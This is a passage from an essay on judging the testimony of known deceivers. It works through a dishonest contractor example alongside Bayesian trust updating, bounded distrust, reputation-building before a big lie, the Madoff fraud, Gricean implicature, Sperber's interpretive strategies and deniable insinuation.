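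Merdes and colleagues give a reason to doubt that these inquirers are ideally rational. After a hearer receives a report, her belief in the claim and her trust in the source depend on each other, so if the claim turns out to be true, she should trust the source more. Simulations of Olsson's model usually drop this connection before the next report. As a result, later reports on the same claim get the wrong weight, and the order in which they arrive affects the result. This weakens the conclusion that perfect reasoners would polarise, but it doesn't help ordinary people much, since they are unlikely to remember every report and recalculate from the beginning.

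Outside evidence can undo this kind of distrust. The homeowner could open the ceiling and look, or listen to other people. In *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020), participants trusted a source less after it made an unlikely claim, but their trust recovered as independent sources agreed with it.

Bovens and Hartmann's model predicts this pattern. With the doubtful neighbour's figures, after the builder's warning she puts the probability of danger at 25 per cent and the probability that he is reliable at 17 per cent. If a second builder, whom she also gave even odds of being reliable, independently says the same, the figures rise to 50 and 33. A third such builder raises them to 75 and 50, which returns the first builder to the even odds he started with. This requires the builders to be independent, however. Participants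 in the experiments lowered their trust again when they learned that the sources had a shared background, such as training at the same poor school.

This remedy fails if the hearer starts to distrust everyone who agrees with the speaker she already distrusts. If a neighbour decides that any builder who finds a fault must be in league with the first, no builder can change her mind. She can check for this by asking herself, before the next builder arrives, what he could say that would persuade her.

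### Acting on a warning she does not believe

At a 12 per cent chance of danger, the wiring is probably safe, but the homeowner may still have reason to act. Suppose that leaving dangerous wiring in place would cost her $15,000 on average, allowing for the chance of a fire, and that rewiring costs $5,000. Rewiring at once makes sense only if the probability of danger is above one third. It would be if an honest contractor had given the warning, but the dishonest contractor's warning leaves it well below that.

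An independent electrician, who will not get the rewiring job, charges $200 for an inspection. If he finds a real fault, she saves $10,000, which is the $15,000 loss minus the $5,000 cost of the work. As with checking a bill, and assuming he is always right, the inspection is worth buying whenever the probability of danger is above $200/$10,000, or 2 per cent. At 12 per cent it saves her nearly $1,200 on average, about six times its price. She can pay for it without believing the contractor, and she would be wise to do so before spending $5,000 even if he were honest.

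Very little of that value comes from the contractor. At her original estimate of 10 per cent, the inspection was already worth $1,000, so she had good reason to buy one before he spoke. His warning adds less than $200, and would change a careful person's decision only if the price fell between the old value and the new one. But few people estimate the risk from each cable in their house, so a liar's warning can be useful because it makes her think about the ceiling.

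Similarly, after the boy who cried wolf has raised three false alarms, the counting formula still gives a one in five chance that his next cry is true. That is high enough to justify a short walk up the hill to check for a wolf.

A liar can make his hearers pay in this way only so often. If the electrician is as fallible as the honest contractor in the table and reports that the cables are sound, the probability of danger falls from 12 per cent to about 1.4 per cent. If the contractor then insists that the electrician missed something, the probability rises only to 1.6 per cent. A second inspection would save her about $160 on average and cost $200, so she can reasonably refuse to pay for one.

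## Which new claims a speaker's record bears on

When the homeowner decided how much to trust the contractor's warning, she assumed that a man who pads his bills would also invent a fault in her wiring, but he might not. Suppose he tells her in a single morning that he has switched off the power, that he worked six hours on Tuesday, and that the cable he has just plastered over is the expensive grade. If she used one score for his honesty, such as the one in four she got from his two false bills, she would doubt all three claims equally. But he has nothing to gain by lying about the power, and he is the one who will touch the wires. He could make money by lying about the hours or the cable, and she can check only the hours.

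### Motive, checking and penalties

People lie more when telling the truth would leave them worse off. *Situational and Dispositional Determinants of Intentional Deceiving* describes a card game in which participants could deceive an opponent. They lied in about 30 per cent of their responses overall, but in about half when they stood to lose. The share of lies in a speaker's record therefore depends partly on which statements the hearer checked. The homeowner has checked the contractor's invoices, where he earns more for every extra hour he bills, so her record probably makes him look less honest than he is on most subjects.

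A speaker with no scruples will lie when

G > qL,

where G is what the lie would bring him, q is the probability that somebody catches it, and L is what he would then lose. Suppose four extra hours on a bill bring in $320. If one customer in ten compares the bill with the work, and a customer who catches him costs him $2,000 in refunds and future jobs, the lie costs him $200 on average and is worth telling. If half of his customers check, it costs him $1,000 and isn't. An honest man would send a correct bill either way. The padded bills therefore show that conscience doesn't stop the contractor, but they don't show that he ignores the risk. To predict what he will do next, the homeowner has to estimate G, q and L again for the new statement.

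Real people are less calculating than this, but liars seem to pay attention to q. Tergiman and Villeval (2021), in *The Way People Lie in Markets*, tested this with a game between project managers and investors. Each manager saw three cards, each equally likely to show a star or a blank, and reported a number of stars to an investor. The manager earned more if the investor invested, whatever the cards showed. The computer then turned over one card at random. If a manager claimed three stars but had none, the card was always blank and exposed the lie. A manager who claimed two could always deny having lied, because a hand with two stars can produce either a star or a blank.

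Some managers met a randomly chosen investor in each of the 27 turns, while others kept the same investor throughout. The table shows, among managers who lied at all, the share who told each kind of lie at least once.

| Lie | Chance that the card exposes it | Changing investors | Same investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims three stars, has none | 100% | 44% | 3% |
| Claims three stars, has one | 67% | 63% | 13% |
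| Claims three stars, has two | 33% | 77% | 50% |
| Claims one or two stars, has fewer | 0% | 86% | 97% |

Lasting partnerships made the managers more honest overall, cutting false announcements from 50 to 31 per cent. But the managers kept telling lies that no card could expose. Similarly, if the contractor's hours had matched his bills for ten years, the homeowner would have learned that he doesn't tell her lies she can easily catch, but much less about whether to believe him about the cable behind the plaster.

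Penalties vary as well. Research cited by Tergiman and Villeval found that about 7 per cent of American financial advisers between 2005 and 2015 had a record of misconduct, and that about a quarter of those had offended more than once. Other firms often hire advisers who lost their jobs for misconduct, which keeps L low. The real rate of repeat offending is presumably higher, because records include only detected misconduct.

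### Bounded distrust

Bounded distrust means distrusting a source on some kinds of claim while relying on it for others. The phrase comes from Scott Alexander's essay *Bounded Distrust* (2022). In its example, a liberal who distrusts Fox News, the conservative American channel, sees it report that a gunman has shot twenty people in Yankee Stadium, with live footage of a screaming crowd. Alexander, himself a liberal who distrusts Fox, would believe the report. He would also believe Fox if it then showed the police announcing the arrest of a Saudi immigrant, even though that story would suit the channel's politics.

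Alexander's reason is that biased news organisations follow unwritten rules. If Fox slants a story, the people who always complain about it complain a little more. If Fox invented a shooting, it would cause a giant scandal and might have to close. These rules have little to do with how much harm a falsehood does. He assumes that Fox, like nearly everyone else, helped to spread the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which did more damage than one invented shooting would.

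Alexander gives a matching example for conservatives. The Washington Post published an article suggesting Abraham Lincoln was friends with Karl Marx, which he thinks misled its readers. The same newspaper reported that nobody had rigged the 2020 presidential election. A conservative who noticed that the Lincoln article was misleading can still believe the election report, because the election claim faced much closer scrutiny. A few people wrote short rebuttals of the Lincoln article and then nobody cared, whereas every major institution examined the election. The historians who praised the Lincoln article were socialists who studied other periods, but the statisticians and security specialists who defended the election were working in their own fields.

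Alexander applies the same reasoning to experts. He thinks academics sometimes obstruct research whose results they dislike but rarely join in asserting a specific falsehood. He therefore counts climatologists' public agreement on global warming as good evidence, although he thinks experts are biased. He admits that he may be overconfident in judging such limits on dishonesty, and that someone who can't learn them may be safer distrusting everyone than believing everyone.

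Under the rule above, q and L are both high for the claims in Alexander's examples. His argument is weaker where a falsehood would be hard to expose, so it gives the homeowner no reason to believe the contractor about hidden cable.

### Who knows where the limits are

In his reply, *On Bounded Distrust*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the central idea and would also believe the report from the stadium, for six reasons. The report makes a specific physical claim, and if it is false everyone will soon know. Fox has much more to lose from a false report than to gain. The story doesn't suit Fox, since mass shootings strengthen the case for gun control. There is live footage, and Fox isn't in the habit of telling this kind of lie. Only the last reason concerns Fox's record. A viewer could apply most of the others, which concern this particular report, to a channel he had never watched before.

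Mowshowitz then considers how confident he would be if there were no footage and the report came from MSNBC or CNN, which he thinks are eager to report mass shootings. He would put the probability that it was true at about 95 per cent. He would still believe it, but he would check if his life depended on it.

Mowshowitz disagrees with Alexander's remark that everyone knows where the lines are. He says that even he isn't sure, that they have moved in the past five years and further over the past thirty, and that people who feel certain about them often contradict one another. He also doubts that the penalties are as large as Alexander supposes. If Fox gave a false identity for a suspect, he expects the network would call it a mistake and most people would forget about it within weeks.

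People infer what a source won't lie about from its past behaviour, and that inference goes out of date when the penalty for lying changes. The contractor may have avoided faking safety warnings because he feared the licensing inspector. If the inspector's office closes, his clean record on safety becomes a poorer guide, and his customers may not hear about the closure.

Zack Davis argues in *conflict theory of bounded distrust* that a government's opponents can probably tell that "revenue enhancements" means higher taxes. He says they call the phrase a lie because they want the public to acknowledge openly what the government did, while its supporters, who don't want that, say that nobody was fooled. Davis is replying to Alexander, who had treated decoding such phrases as a skill: "savvy" people understand what the government means, while "clueless" people take it at its word, lose money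 and stop believing anything it says.

In the discussion below the essay, Davis put the problem more generally. When somebody assures a hearer that a source wouldn't lie about the thing it claims, the hearer can't tell from the assurance alone whether that person is right or in league with the source.

A commenter objected that understanding how a source deceives people doesn't make anyone its accomplice, and cited the essay's own example of a driver who offers a police officer a bribe by asking whether they could "take care of the ticket here." An honest officer understands the offer as well as a corrupt one. This is a good answer to the suggestion that savvy people are collaborators, but it is still risky to rely on somebody else's account of what a source would never do.

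Such an account is testimony, so the hearer can assess it as she would any other. Suppose the contractor's brother-in-law tells the homeowner that the contractor might falsify an invoice but would never lie about safety. She can ask what the brother-in-law stands to gain and what would happen to a contractor who lied about safety. If he names an authority that has taken away licences for such lies, she can ring the authority to check, and his motives then matter much less. If he can say only that the contractor isn't that sort of man, she has to rely on his word.

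### Telling the truth in order to be believed later

A source that has always kept to a limit may still cross it once if it has enough to gain. Mowshowitz calls this a source's "One Time", after a poker players' joke about the one time they need to be lucky. He would doubt the stadium report only if so much depended on it that Fox might think it worth sacrificing its credibility. In that case, a good record makes matters worse because it leads people to believe the lie.

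Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models this kind of betrayal. A hearer must repeatedly decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives she doesn't know, and she learns afterwards whether each piece of advice was true. He may be a friend, who wants what she wants and tells her the truth, or an enemy, who gains when she goes wrong. An enemy who lies gains immediately but reveals that he is an enemy, whereas telling the truth forgoes that gain and makes her more inclined to believe him next time. Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001) describes the enemy as investing in his reputation when he tells the truth and exploiting it when he lies. An enemy therefore has reason to be truthful while little is at stake, and to lie once the stakes justify losing her trust.

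Let t be the hearer's probability that the adviser is a friend, and e the probability that an enemy would tell the truth on this occasion. By Bayes' rule, a true report changes t to

t / (t + (1 − t)e).

Suppose she starts with even odds that the speaker is an enemy. If an enemy would tell the truth on small matters 10 per cent of the time, one true report raises her trust to 91 per cent. If an enemy would do so 90 per cent of the time, one true report raises it only to 53 per cent, and she would need 22 in a row to reach 91 per cent.

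The same record can also justify believing one statement and doubting another. After one true report, with e at 0.9, the adviser has a 95 per cent chance of telling the truth about the next small matter, since even an enemy usually would. If the next matter is so important that an enemy would certainly lie, the chance is only 53 per cent. A hearer who only counted the adviser's true statements would trust him equally on both.

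Listeners trust a true report most when they think enemies rarely make one, which is also when an enemy gains most by making one. As more enemies do this, listeners should learn to give early honesty less weight. Perfect reasoners would reach a balance between these two tendencies, but Ettinger and Jehiel (2020) found in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* that real people don't.

In one experimental game, a sender sent 20 messages, each stating whether a hidden number was 0 or 1. After each message, the receiver chose a value between 0 and 1, trying to get as close as possible to the hidden number, and then learned the number. The fifth message counted five times as much as any other. In the standard version, one sender in five was a computer that always told the truth, and the rest were people who earned more when the receiver did badly. About 28 per cent of the human senders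 told the truth four times and then lied in the fifth message, twice the share expected if players reasoned perfectly. These senders earned an average of 361 points over the first five messages, compared with 292 for those who had lied earlier.

After four true messages, a receiver was slightly more likely to be facing a person who was about to lie than the computer. Yet on average receivers trusted the fifth message about as much as the fourth. Among those who had seen no lie, 57 per cent never became more cautious from one message to the next, even at the fifth. Another 24 per cent became more cautious only at the fifth, and they could expect to earn 695 points, compared with 615 for the first group.

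Ettinger and Jehiel suggest that many receivers judged senders by their average rate of lying. The receivers knew that human senders lied in about half of their messages. Someone who assumed that a human sender was equally likely to lie in every message would conclude, after four true messages, that there was an 80 per cent chance that the sender was the computer and only a 10 per cent chance that the fifth message was false. The arithmetic is correct, but it is a mistake to assume that a liar's average rate applies to the message on which he has the most to gain.

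The game was artificial in some ways. Its rules forced human senders to lie roughly ten times in twenty, and in the standard version nobody told the receivers that these senders wanted to mislead them. Telling the receivers made little difference in their first two games, though they learned something with more practice. Outside a laboratory, people seldom get to practice like this, with a new liar each time and the same stakes.

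Suspecting advisers with good records can also lead honest ones to mislead, because they care about their reputations. Morris considers an adviser who shares the hearer's aims but whom she suspects of favouring one decision. A biased adviser recommends that decision more often than an honest one, so anyone who recommends it loses some of her trust, even if the recommendation proves correct. For example, an honest electrician who reports a real fault may lose her trust because a dishonest one would report a fault too. If he cares enough about keeping her trust for later, he may tell her that the wiring is fine. In Morris's model, this concern can become so strong that the hearer learns nothing from the adviser.

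Many people would give an untried contractor small jobs first. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) gives some support to this approach, although in its model the doubtful party receives advice instead of giving it. For instance, a manufacturer tells a retailer what it knows about demand, but the retailer may have different aims. When the possible conflict is large, the arrangement that serves both sides best begins with small stakes that grow over time. The retailer has a reason to behave well early on because more important decisions lie ahead, but that reason is gone by the last decision. Small jobs limit what a homeowner can lose while she learns about a contractor, and the prospect of larger ones likewise gives him a reason to do them honestly. She learns less from them about how he will behave on the largest job she will ever offer him.

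### Confidence tricks and Bernard Madoff

In a confidence trick, the swindler lets the victim win a small bet or collect a small profit before asking for a large sum. Ettinger and Jehiel retell a milder example from the psychologist Robert Cialdini. When the first guest in a large dinner party ordered a starter, a waiter called Vincent would say that it wasn't at its best that evening and recommend a cheaper one. Once he had won the party's trust, he would recommend the most expensive wine. During the Second World War, German intelligence took control of a Soviet spy network, the Red Orchestra, and went on sending Moscow accurate and important information, presumably so that Moscow would believe a false message when it mattered.

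Vincent's trick complicates the common advice to trust people who speak against their own interests. In *Who to Trust*, Friedman describes a camera shop that twice advised him against buying a gadget, once because a mail-in service would convert his slides better and more cheaply. He concluded that he could trust the shop if he ever needed another camera. He also credits the Huffington Post, a left-leaning news site, for publishing an article that contradicted President Obama's warning about Social Security payments. But Vincent also seemed to speak against his interests, when he was giving up a few dollars on a starter to gain far more on the wine.

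The camera shop is still better evidence than the waiter, Vincent, because it hopes to see the same customer for years. Vincent may never serve the party again, so he loses little if they resent the bill. A hearer can compare what the speaker has given up with what he could now gain by lying, and consider how much future business a lie would risk. If the contractor once told the homeowner that a dripping tap needed only a new washer, he gave up perhaps $100. That is some reason to believe him about a $150 repair but a poor reason to believe him about a $5,000 one, especially if he plans to retire in the spring.

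Friedman also suggests testing a source by asking a question the hearer can already answer. He would ask a supposed history expert whether Marco Polo brought pasta from China, and distrust anyone who confidently agreed. This tests the source's knowledge and care. To test honesty, the hearer needs a question that a dishonest speaker would be tempted to answer falsely, and the speaker mustn't realise that she knows the answer. Suppose an engineer the homeowner trusts has just told her that her boiler is sound, and she asks the contractor whether it needs replacing. If a cheat would say yes 80 per cent of the time and an honest man never would, an answer of no raises her confidence that the contractor is honest from 50 to 83 per cent. If she mentions the engineer first, a cheat will also say no, and she learns nothing about the contractor's honesty.

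Bernard Madoff's investors relied on evidence that did little to distinguish an honest fund from a fraud. Madoff, a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock market, ran a Ponzi scheme, which pays existing investors with money from new ones. He sent clients statements of trades he had never made, and he paid them when they asked for their money. An honest fund pays on request, but so does a Ponzi scheme until its money runs out. If a fraud would pay 99 per cent of requests before it collapses, ten successful withdrawals should raise an investor's confidence that the fund is honest from 50 per cent to less than 53. Madoff also ran a genuine trading firm, and its good reputation may have reassured people about the fraudulent business.

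The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, had the power to look for better evidence. Its Inspector General reported in 2009 that the SEC had received six substantive complaints about Madoff's operation between 1992 and 2008, and had conducted three examinations and two investigations without discovering the fraud. When Madoff gave evasive or contradictory answers, staff accepted his explanations as plausible. In 2006 he gave them his account number at the clearing house that would have held his clients' shares. He told the Inspector General that he had expected a call to the clearing house to expose him, and was astonished that staff didn't follow up.

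Tergiman and Villeval class Ponzi schemes such as Madoff's as frauds that somebody will almost surely detect, and a company's inflated earnings announcements as deniable. Madoff's scheme came to light only after many years, although one telephone call could have exposed it. Each investor may have assumed that the SEC had already checked. The q in the rule for liars is therefore the probability that somebody will check, which may be much lower than the probability that a check would succeed. A hearer who thinks "he wouldn't dare, it would be too easy to find out" should make sure that somebody is trying to find out.

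Madoff's fraud also damaged trust in people who had nothing to do with it. Tergiman and Villeval cite an estimate that his victims lost about $17 billion directly, while the loss of trust reduced investment by about $430 billion. Some caution about other advisers was reasonable, since the case showed how little the regulator had checked. But his lies were evidence about them only to the extent that they had the same opportunity to deceive and were as weakly supervised.

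### Deciding whether an old lie counts

Before the homeowner applies the padded bills to something new that the contractor tells her, she can ask the following questions.

1. Would a lie now serve the same purpose as the old one? He padded the bills to get more of her money. A false claim about the grade of the cable would do that too, but a false claim about his weekend wouldn't.
2. Is anyone likely to catch it? If he knows that she now checks his hours, his old lies about hours are a poorer guide to his next bill than to the cable she can't see.
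3. What would he lose if somebody did? A customer who finds a padded bill may ask for a refund. A false safety certificate could cost him his licence, so the bills are weaker evidence that he would forge one.
4. Does he stand to gain more than he ever has from lying to her? If so, his true statements on smaller matters shouldn't reassure her much.
5. Has anything changed since the old lie? He may have run into debt, or he may have taken a job with a firm that audits its invoices.

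The answers mostly count against his warning about the wiring. Like the bills, the warning could bring him money from her, but the profit would be perhaps $2,000 instead of $320. She had hired him again after catching him twice, so he had little reason to fear losing her business. She knows nothing about wiring, and he may have expected her to take his word for it. The one point in his favour is that any electrician could expose a false warning, but that would deter him only if he thought she would call one. So she reasonably assumed that the bills bear on the warning, though she would have had stronger grounds if she had caught him inventing a fault before.

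The bills have almost no bearing on whether he has switched off the power. He has no motive to lie about it, and a lie would put him in danger too. But he could have thrown the wrong switch by mistake, which would be just as dangerous for her. She should use a voltage tester before she touches a wire, as she should with even the most honest electrician.

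## What a deceiver's ambiguous words should be taken to mean

Before the homeowner can decide whether to believe the contractor, she has to know what he is claiming. Suppose he has run a new cable above the kitchen ceiling, and she asks him whether anybody has checked it. "I had an electrician here on Tuesday," he says. That is true, but the electrician came to collect a ladder and never looked at the cable. An honest man who gave this answer would mean that the electrician had checked it. She has to decide whether to take the contractor's words the same way, or more narrowly because he has lied to her before.

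### Why understanding requires charity

Donald Davidson asked how someone could understand a speaker without knowing anything about his language or beliefs, a task he called radical interpretation. Suppose a man makes the same few sounds whenever a rabbit runs past. He may mean that there is a rabbit and be right, or mean that there is a crow and be wrong every time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains how an interpreter could choose between these readings.

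1. She can't tell what his sentences mean without knowing what he believes, and she can't tell what he believes without knowing what his sentences mean. She has to work out both together.
2. She can make a start if she can tell that he holds a sentence true before she knows what it means.
3. She then assumes that his beliefs are mostly true by her own lights, at least about simple things in plain view. If rabbits prompt the sentence, she takes him to believe that there is a rabbit, and takes the sentence to say so.
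4. She tests this guess against what he says and does later, and adjusts the beliefs and the meanings until they fit together.

Any single guess about what a speaker means may be wrong. But Davidson thought the general assumption of charity was necessary, because without it an interpreter could not connect the speaker's words with anything. "Charity is forced upon us," he wrote, in a passage quoted in *A New Approach to Charity*.

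According to *Davidson's philosophy of language of the field linguist*, Davidson held that all the evidence for an interpretation comes from what makes speakers assent to a sentence or dissent from it. But a speaker's assent is evidence that he holds the sentence true only when he is sincere. If he announces rabbits when he sees crows, an interpreter who trusts him will mistranslate his words. Stokhof (2003), in *Lies, lies, lies …*, replies that an interpreter can detect even a perennial liar, because what people say is linked to what they do, and they can't fully control what they do. For example, a man who denies that there is a rabbit and then reaches for his net reveals that he was lying. Stokhof concedes that a liar who could separate his words completely from his conduct would escape detection.

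The homeowner's task is much easier because she learned English from many people, so one contractor's lies can't mislead her about what "electrician" means. *A New Approach to Charity* objects that Davidson and Quine move too quickly from interpreting a foreign tribe to interpreting friends and colleagues, whose words and habits we already know well.

Davidson's principle of charity also applies to a speaker's beliefs, and a liar's beliefs differ from his statements. Assuming that the contractor's beliefs are true can therefore be a reason to doubt his sincerity. If he looks at a new cable and calls it frayed, he is using "frayed" in an odd sense, misjudging what he sees, or lying. The more confident his listener is that he speaks ordinary English and can recognize a frayed cable, the more reason she has to think he is lying.

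She can therefore drop charity about sincerity but keep charity about meaning, as she did with the padded bills. *Take My Word for It* (2010), a philosophy thesis from Rhodes University in South Africa, ties sincerity more closely to meaning. It holds that language users are obliged to take one another as sincere, because communication would otherwise be impossible. But like the presumptive right to trust, this obligation lapses when the hearer knows the speaker is untrustworthy.

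### How a true sentence misleads

*Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) explains how people mean more than they say. Under Grice's cooperative principle, speakers should contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. More specifically, they should give as much information as the other person needs, avoid saying what they believe to be false or lack evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. Hearers assume that speakers follow these rules, and use that assumption to fill in what the words leave out. When a stranded driver says that he is out of petrol and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner, the driver infers that the garage is open, or at least may be, because the remark would otherwise be irrelevant.

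The homeowner can work out the contractor's answer in the same way.

1. He said that an electrician was in the house on Tuesday.
2. She had asked whether anybody had checked the cable, so his answer is relevant only if he thinks that the electrician checked it.
3. He knows that she can see this, and he has done nothing to stop her from thinking it.
4. So he means that the electrician checked the cable.

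The second step assumes he is cooperative, and he isn't. He has quietly broken the rule about relevance, and Grice says that doing so can mislead. Like John when Mary mentioned Valentino's illness, the homeowner supplies the false part herself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, people work out such implications all the time, mostly without noticing. A month later, she could easily believe he had told her outright that the electrician checked the cable.

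Vague answers can mislead in a similar way. In another of Grice's examples, a man planning a holiday in France asks where a friend lives and hears "Somewhere in the South of France." He concludes that the speaker doesn't know which town, since a cooperative speaker who knew would have named it. If the homeowner asks where the cable came from and the contractor says "somewhere in town," she will suppose that he has forgotten which shop sold it, when he may remember pulling it out of a skip.

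### Sperber's three strategies

Sperber's *Understanding verbal understanding* (1994) describes three strategies for working out what a speaker means. In each, the hearer considers possible readings in the order they come to mind. The strategies differ in what she assumes about the speaker, and so in which reading she accepts.

A hearer who uses naive optimism assumes the speaker means well and knows what she will find relevant. She accepts the first reading that is worth her attention. Suppose the homeowner has been worrying all morning about her bathroom fan's wiring but has never mentioned it to the contractor. When he says he had an electrician in on Tuesday, she may take him to mean that the electrician checked the fan.

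A cautiously optimistic listener allows that the speaker may have misjudged what is on her mind. She accepts the first reading that he could have expected her to think of and find relevant. She rejects the reading about the fan because the contractor doesn't know she is worried about it, and takes the next one, that the electrician checked the new cable. She has now understood him correctly, but she still assumes that he means well.

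That assumption causes trouble if a neighbour tells her that the electrician left after two minutes, carrying a ladder. A well-meaning contractor who knew this wouldn't want her to think that anybody had checked the cable. If she still assumes that he means well, she has to reject the correct reading, that he wanted her to think it had been checked, and find another, such as that he mentioned the electrician to explain the mud in the hall. As Sperber writes, "When you take benevolence for granted, you cannot recognise bad faith or lies." She can't drop the assumption and keep the strategy, because the strategy is to choose the reading that a well-meaning speaker would want to convey.

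In Sperber's third strategy, sophisticated understanding, the hearer assumes only that the speaker wants to seem well-meaning and competent. She takes the contractor to mean the first thing he might have expected to seem relevant to her, which is again that the electrician checked the cable. She now knows what he wanted her to believe, but she doesn't believe it. Sperber points out that understanding a speaker means recognising what he intends his hearer to believe, and the hearer needn't think he believes it himself. So she can understand the contractor without charitably assuming that he is sincere.

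She can use this strategy even if the neighbour saw nothing. She would interpret the words the same way and then ask whether the contractor believes what he implied or is trying to mislead her. So she shouldn't read a known deceiver's words more narrowly than an honest man's. If she took the contractor to mean only that an electrician had been in the house, she would overlook the deception and have no grounds to complain of it later. But she can be more selective about what she relies on. He could expect her to check whether an electrician came, so that part may well be true. He avoided saying that the electrician had checked the cable, and she has no good reason to believe that the electrician did.

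Sperber thinks the optimistic strategies are usually enough among people who know one another well and mean well. *Epistemic Vigilance, Cautious Optimism and Sophisticated Understanding* suggests that hearers move to more complex strategies when they notice a speaker's linguistic mistakes, realise they have misunderstood, or discover the speaker is trying to mislead them. The contractor's padded bills give the homeowner reason enough to start with the sophisticated strategy, at least when money is involved.

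### Insinuation and deniability

The contractor hoped that the homeowner wouldn't notice the gap between what he said and what he wanted her to believe. Someone who insinuates a threat wants his hearer to recognize the threat but be unable to hold him to it. Camp's *Just saying, just kidding* describes how such a speaker says something with a harmless literal meaning to convey a risky message that he leaves unstated. If anyone objects, he replies that he was "just saying" the harmless part. In 1926 a Michigan newspaper reported that bank robbers in Detroit had stopped a cashier in the street, asked about his children, and said it would be a pity if anything happened to break up his nice little family.

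During a dispute over a bill, the contractor might similarly tell the homeowner that it would be a shame if her new ceiling came down. The threat may get her to pay, and if she calls the police instead, he can claim he was only talking about the plaster.

Camp argues that such denials succeed, even when everybody in the conversation knows what the speaker meant, because the hearer reached the risky message through unspoken assumptions about the situation, the tone of voice and the people involved. These assumptions are hard to prove to anyone else, so the speaker can pretend that the conversation rested on different ones, under which his words were innocent.

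Camp's main example is a remark President Donald Trump made to James Comey, the FBI director. Trump said he hoped Comey could see his way clear to "letting Flynn go," referring to his former adviser Michael Flynn. Comey told a Senate committee that he took this as a direction because of the subject, the speaker, and the fact that they were alone. Senator James Risch, a fellow Republican of Trump's, objected that Trump had only said "I hope" and had not ordered anything.

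Elizabeth Fricker argues that a hearer can hold a speaker to a statement but never to an insinuation, because the speaker can always lie about his private intentions. Camp disagrees. She thinks a denial is plausible only if some other reading was reasonable at that point in the conversation and would have made the remark at least minimally cooperative. The speaker is responsible for what a reasonable speaker would expect a reasonable hearer to understand, whatever he later says he intended. If even the remotest reinterpretation were a sufficient excuse, an insinuation would be a "get out of jail free" card, according to the Blog of the APA's *Philosophy in the Contemporary World* (2017).

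Camp's standard works well on known deceivers because it doesn't depend on what they say they meant, which is only more testimony from the same source. It also lets a hearer consider the speaker's record. If the contractor has said the same thing about falling ceilings to three other customers who were slow to pay, the innocent reading is much less reasonable.

Deniable wording isn't itself evidence of deceit, however. Camp mentions people who hint at romantic interest, or at wanting a raise, to spare themselves or the other person embarrassment. Sometimes the hearer also prefers to leave things unsaid. MIT News reports the philosopher Berstler's account of why people keep up such pretences at work. In its example, Linda is angry that Brad divulged company secrets, but she is courteous to him officially and shows her resentment only informally, because an open accusation could start a fight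 she doesn't want. The homeowner may likewise choose to treat a threat as a remark about plaster if she needs the ceiling finished by Friday.

### "Seriously, not literally"

In 2016 the journalist Salena Zito wrote that the press took Trump literally but not seriously, while his supporters took him seriously but not literally. She was describing two audiences, but others have turned her remark into advice. *What Post-Truth Politics Does to the Belief-Desire Model* (Chouraqui, 2026) discusses the idea that people ought to listen to some politicians this way. A hearer who follows the advice replaces an implausible statement with a more sensible one that the speaker presumably meant. This is often right for obvious exaggerations, but it gives very different results for two well-known statements.

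At a rally in August 2016, Trump called President Barack Obama "the founder of ISIS." This is literally false. The more sensible reading is that Obama's policies created a vacuum that helped the group take power, which is at least debatable. But as Camp recounts, when Trump had the chance to say he meant only this, he replied, "No, I meant he's the founder of ISIS." After further criticism, he said he had been sarcastic. Anyone who took him to be talking about the effects of Obama's policies was crediting him with a view he had explicitly rejected.

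*A New Approach to Charity* discusses a similar objection that Paul Thagard and Richard Nisbett made to very strong forms of charity. The philosopher G. W. F. Hegel wrote that a moving thing is both here and not here at once. Thagard and Nisbett argued that a translator who removed this contradiction would fail to take him seriously, since he evidently meant it. They agreed that nobody should call a speaker irrational without good evidence, but rejected the rule that the evidence must be overwhelming. Trump's reply is good evidence against the milder reading, though not conclusive, because he may have been keeping up an exaggeration that he expected his supporters to recognise.

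The second statement came from Bill Clinton, a Democratic president, who said of his relationship with Monica Lewinsky, a former White House intern, "There is no sexual relationship." He later defended this by saying that its truth depended on what the meaning of "is" is. The affair was over when he spoke, so the sentence was literally true. But people wanted to know whether there had ever been an affair, and a cooperative speaker wouldn't have answered only for the present. A listener who took him seriously and not literally would therefore have falsely concluded that there had never been one.

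The advice therefore makes Trump's statement more defensible and Clinton's less so. Someone who wanted both men to seem truthful could read Trump loosely and Clinton strictly, and a partisan could do this for just one side. A hearer who always picks the reading that makes a statement true will rarely catch a politician in a falsehood. It is fairer to hold both men to what they could expect reasonable listeners to understand. By that standard, Clinton denied the affair. Trump's case is harder because many people at the rally may have heard only an accusation of blame. Still, his own insistence is a reason to hold him to more than the claim about a vacuum.

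Chouraqui thinks some political speech wins support whether or not the audience believes it. One of his examples is Sidney Powell, a lawyer for Trump, who said that Dominion's voting machines had helped falsify the 2020 election. When Dominion sued for libel, her side argued that no reasonable person would conclude that the statements were "truly statements of fact." A hearer who accepts this argument, whatever its merits in court, can't also treat Powell's statements as testimony that somebody rigged the election.

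### Considering a good reading without favouring it

In an online debate about the principle of charity, one participant suggested searching hard for reasonable readings, so as not to overlook them, while keeping the bad readings in mind. The hearer would not treat the reasonable readings as more likely than the evidence supports.

Suppose the contractor tells the homeowner, "Don't worry about the inspector." She first takes this to mean that he plans to avoid an inspection. When she looks for a more charitable reading, she sees that he may already have booked the inspection. She can use Bayes' rule to work out how likely this is.

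If he had booked the inspection, he would probably have told her the day, so she puts the chance of such a vague remark at 0.1. If he is avoiding it, she puts the chance at 0.4. The remark therefore cuts the odds that he booked it to a quarter of what they were. For a contractor who books nine inspections out of ten, the odds fall from 9:1 to 9:4, and the good reading is still 69 per cent likely. For one who she thinks books only one in four, they fall from 1:3 to 1:12, and the good reading is only about 8 per cent likely. Although she considers both readings in each case, the same words should lead her to different conclusions about the two men.

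Another participant defended ordinary charity as a correction for bias, because people tend to assume their opponents mean something sillier than they do. This is a good reason to look for better readings, and even to give them somewhat more weight than they seem to deserve at first. But as with Hanlon's razor, the correction can go too far. The homeowner may not be biased against the contractor at all, since she hired him again after she had caught him twice.

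She can also reply as if he meant the charitable reading, without believing that he did. If she says, "Good, what day is he coming?", an honest contractor will tell her, and a dishonest one will have to invent a date that she can check with the inspector's office. This is different from constructing the best case for skipping the inspection, because the contractor may never have had that case in mind.

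### When to ask what he meant

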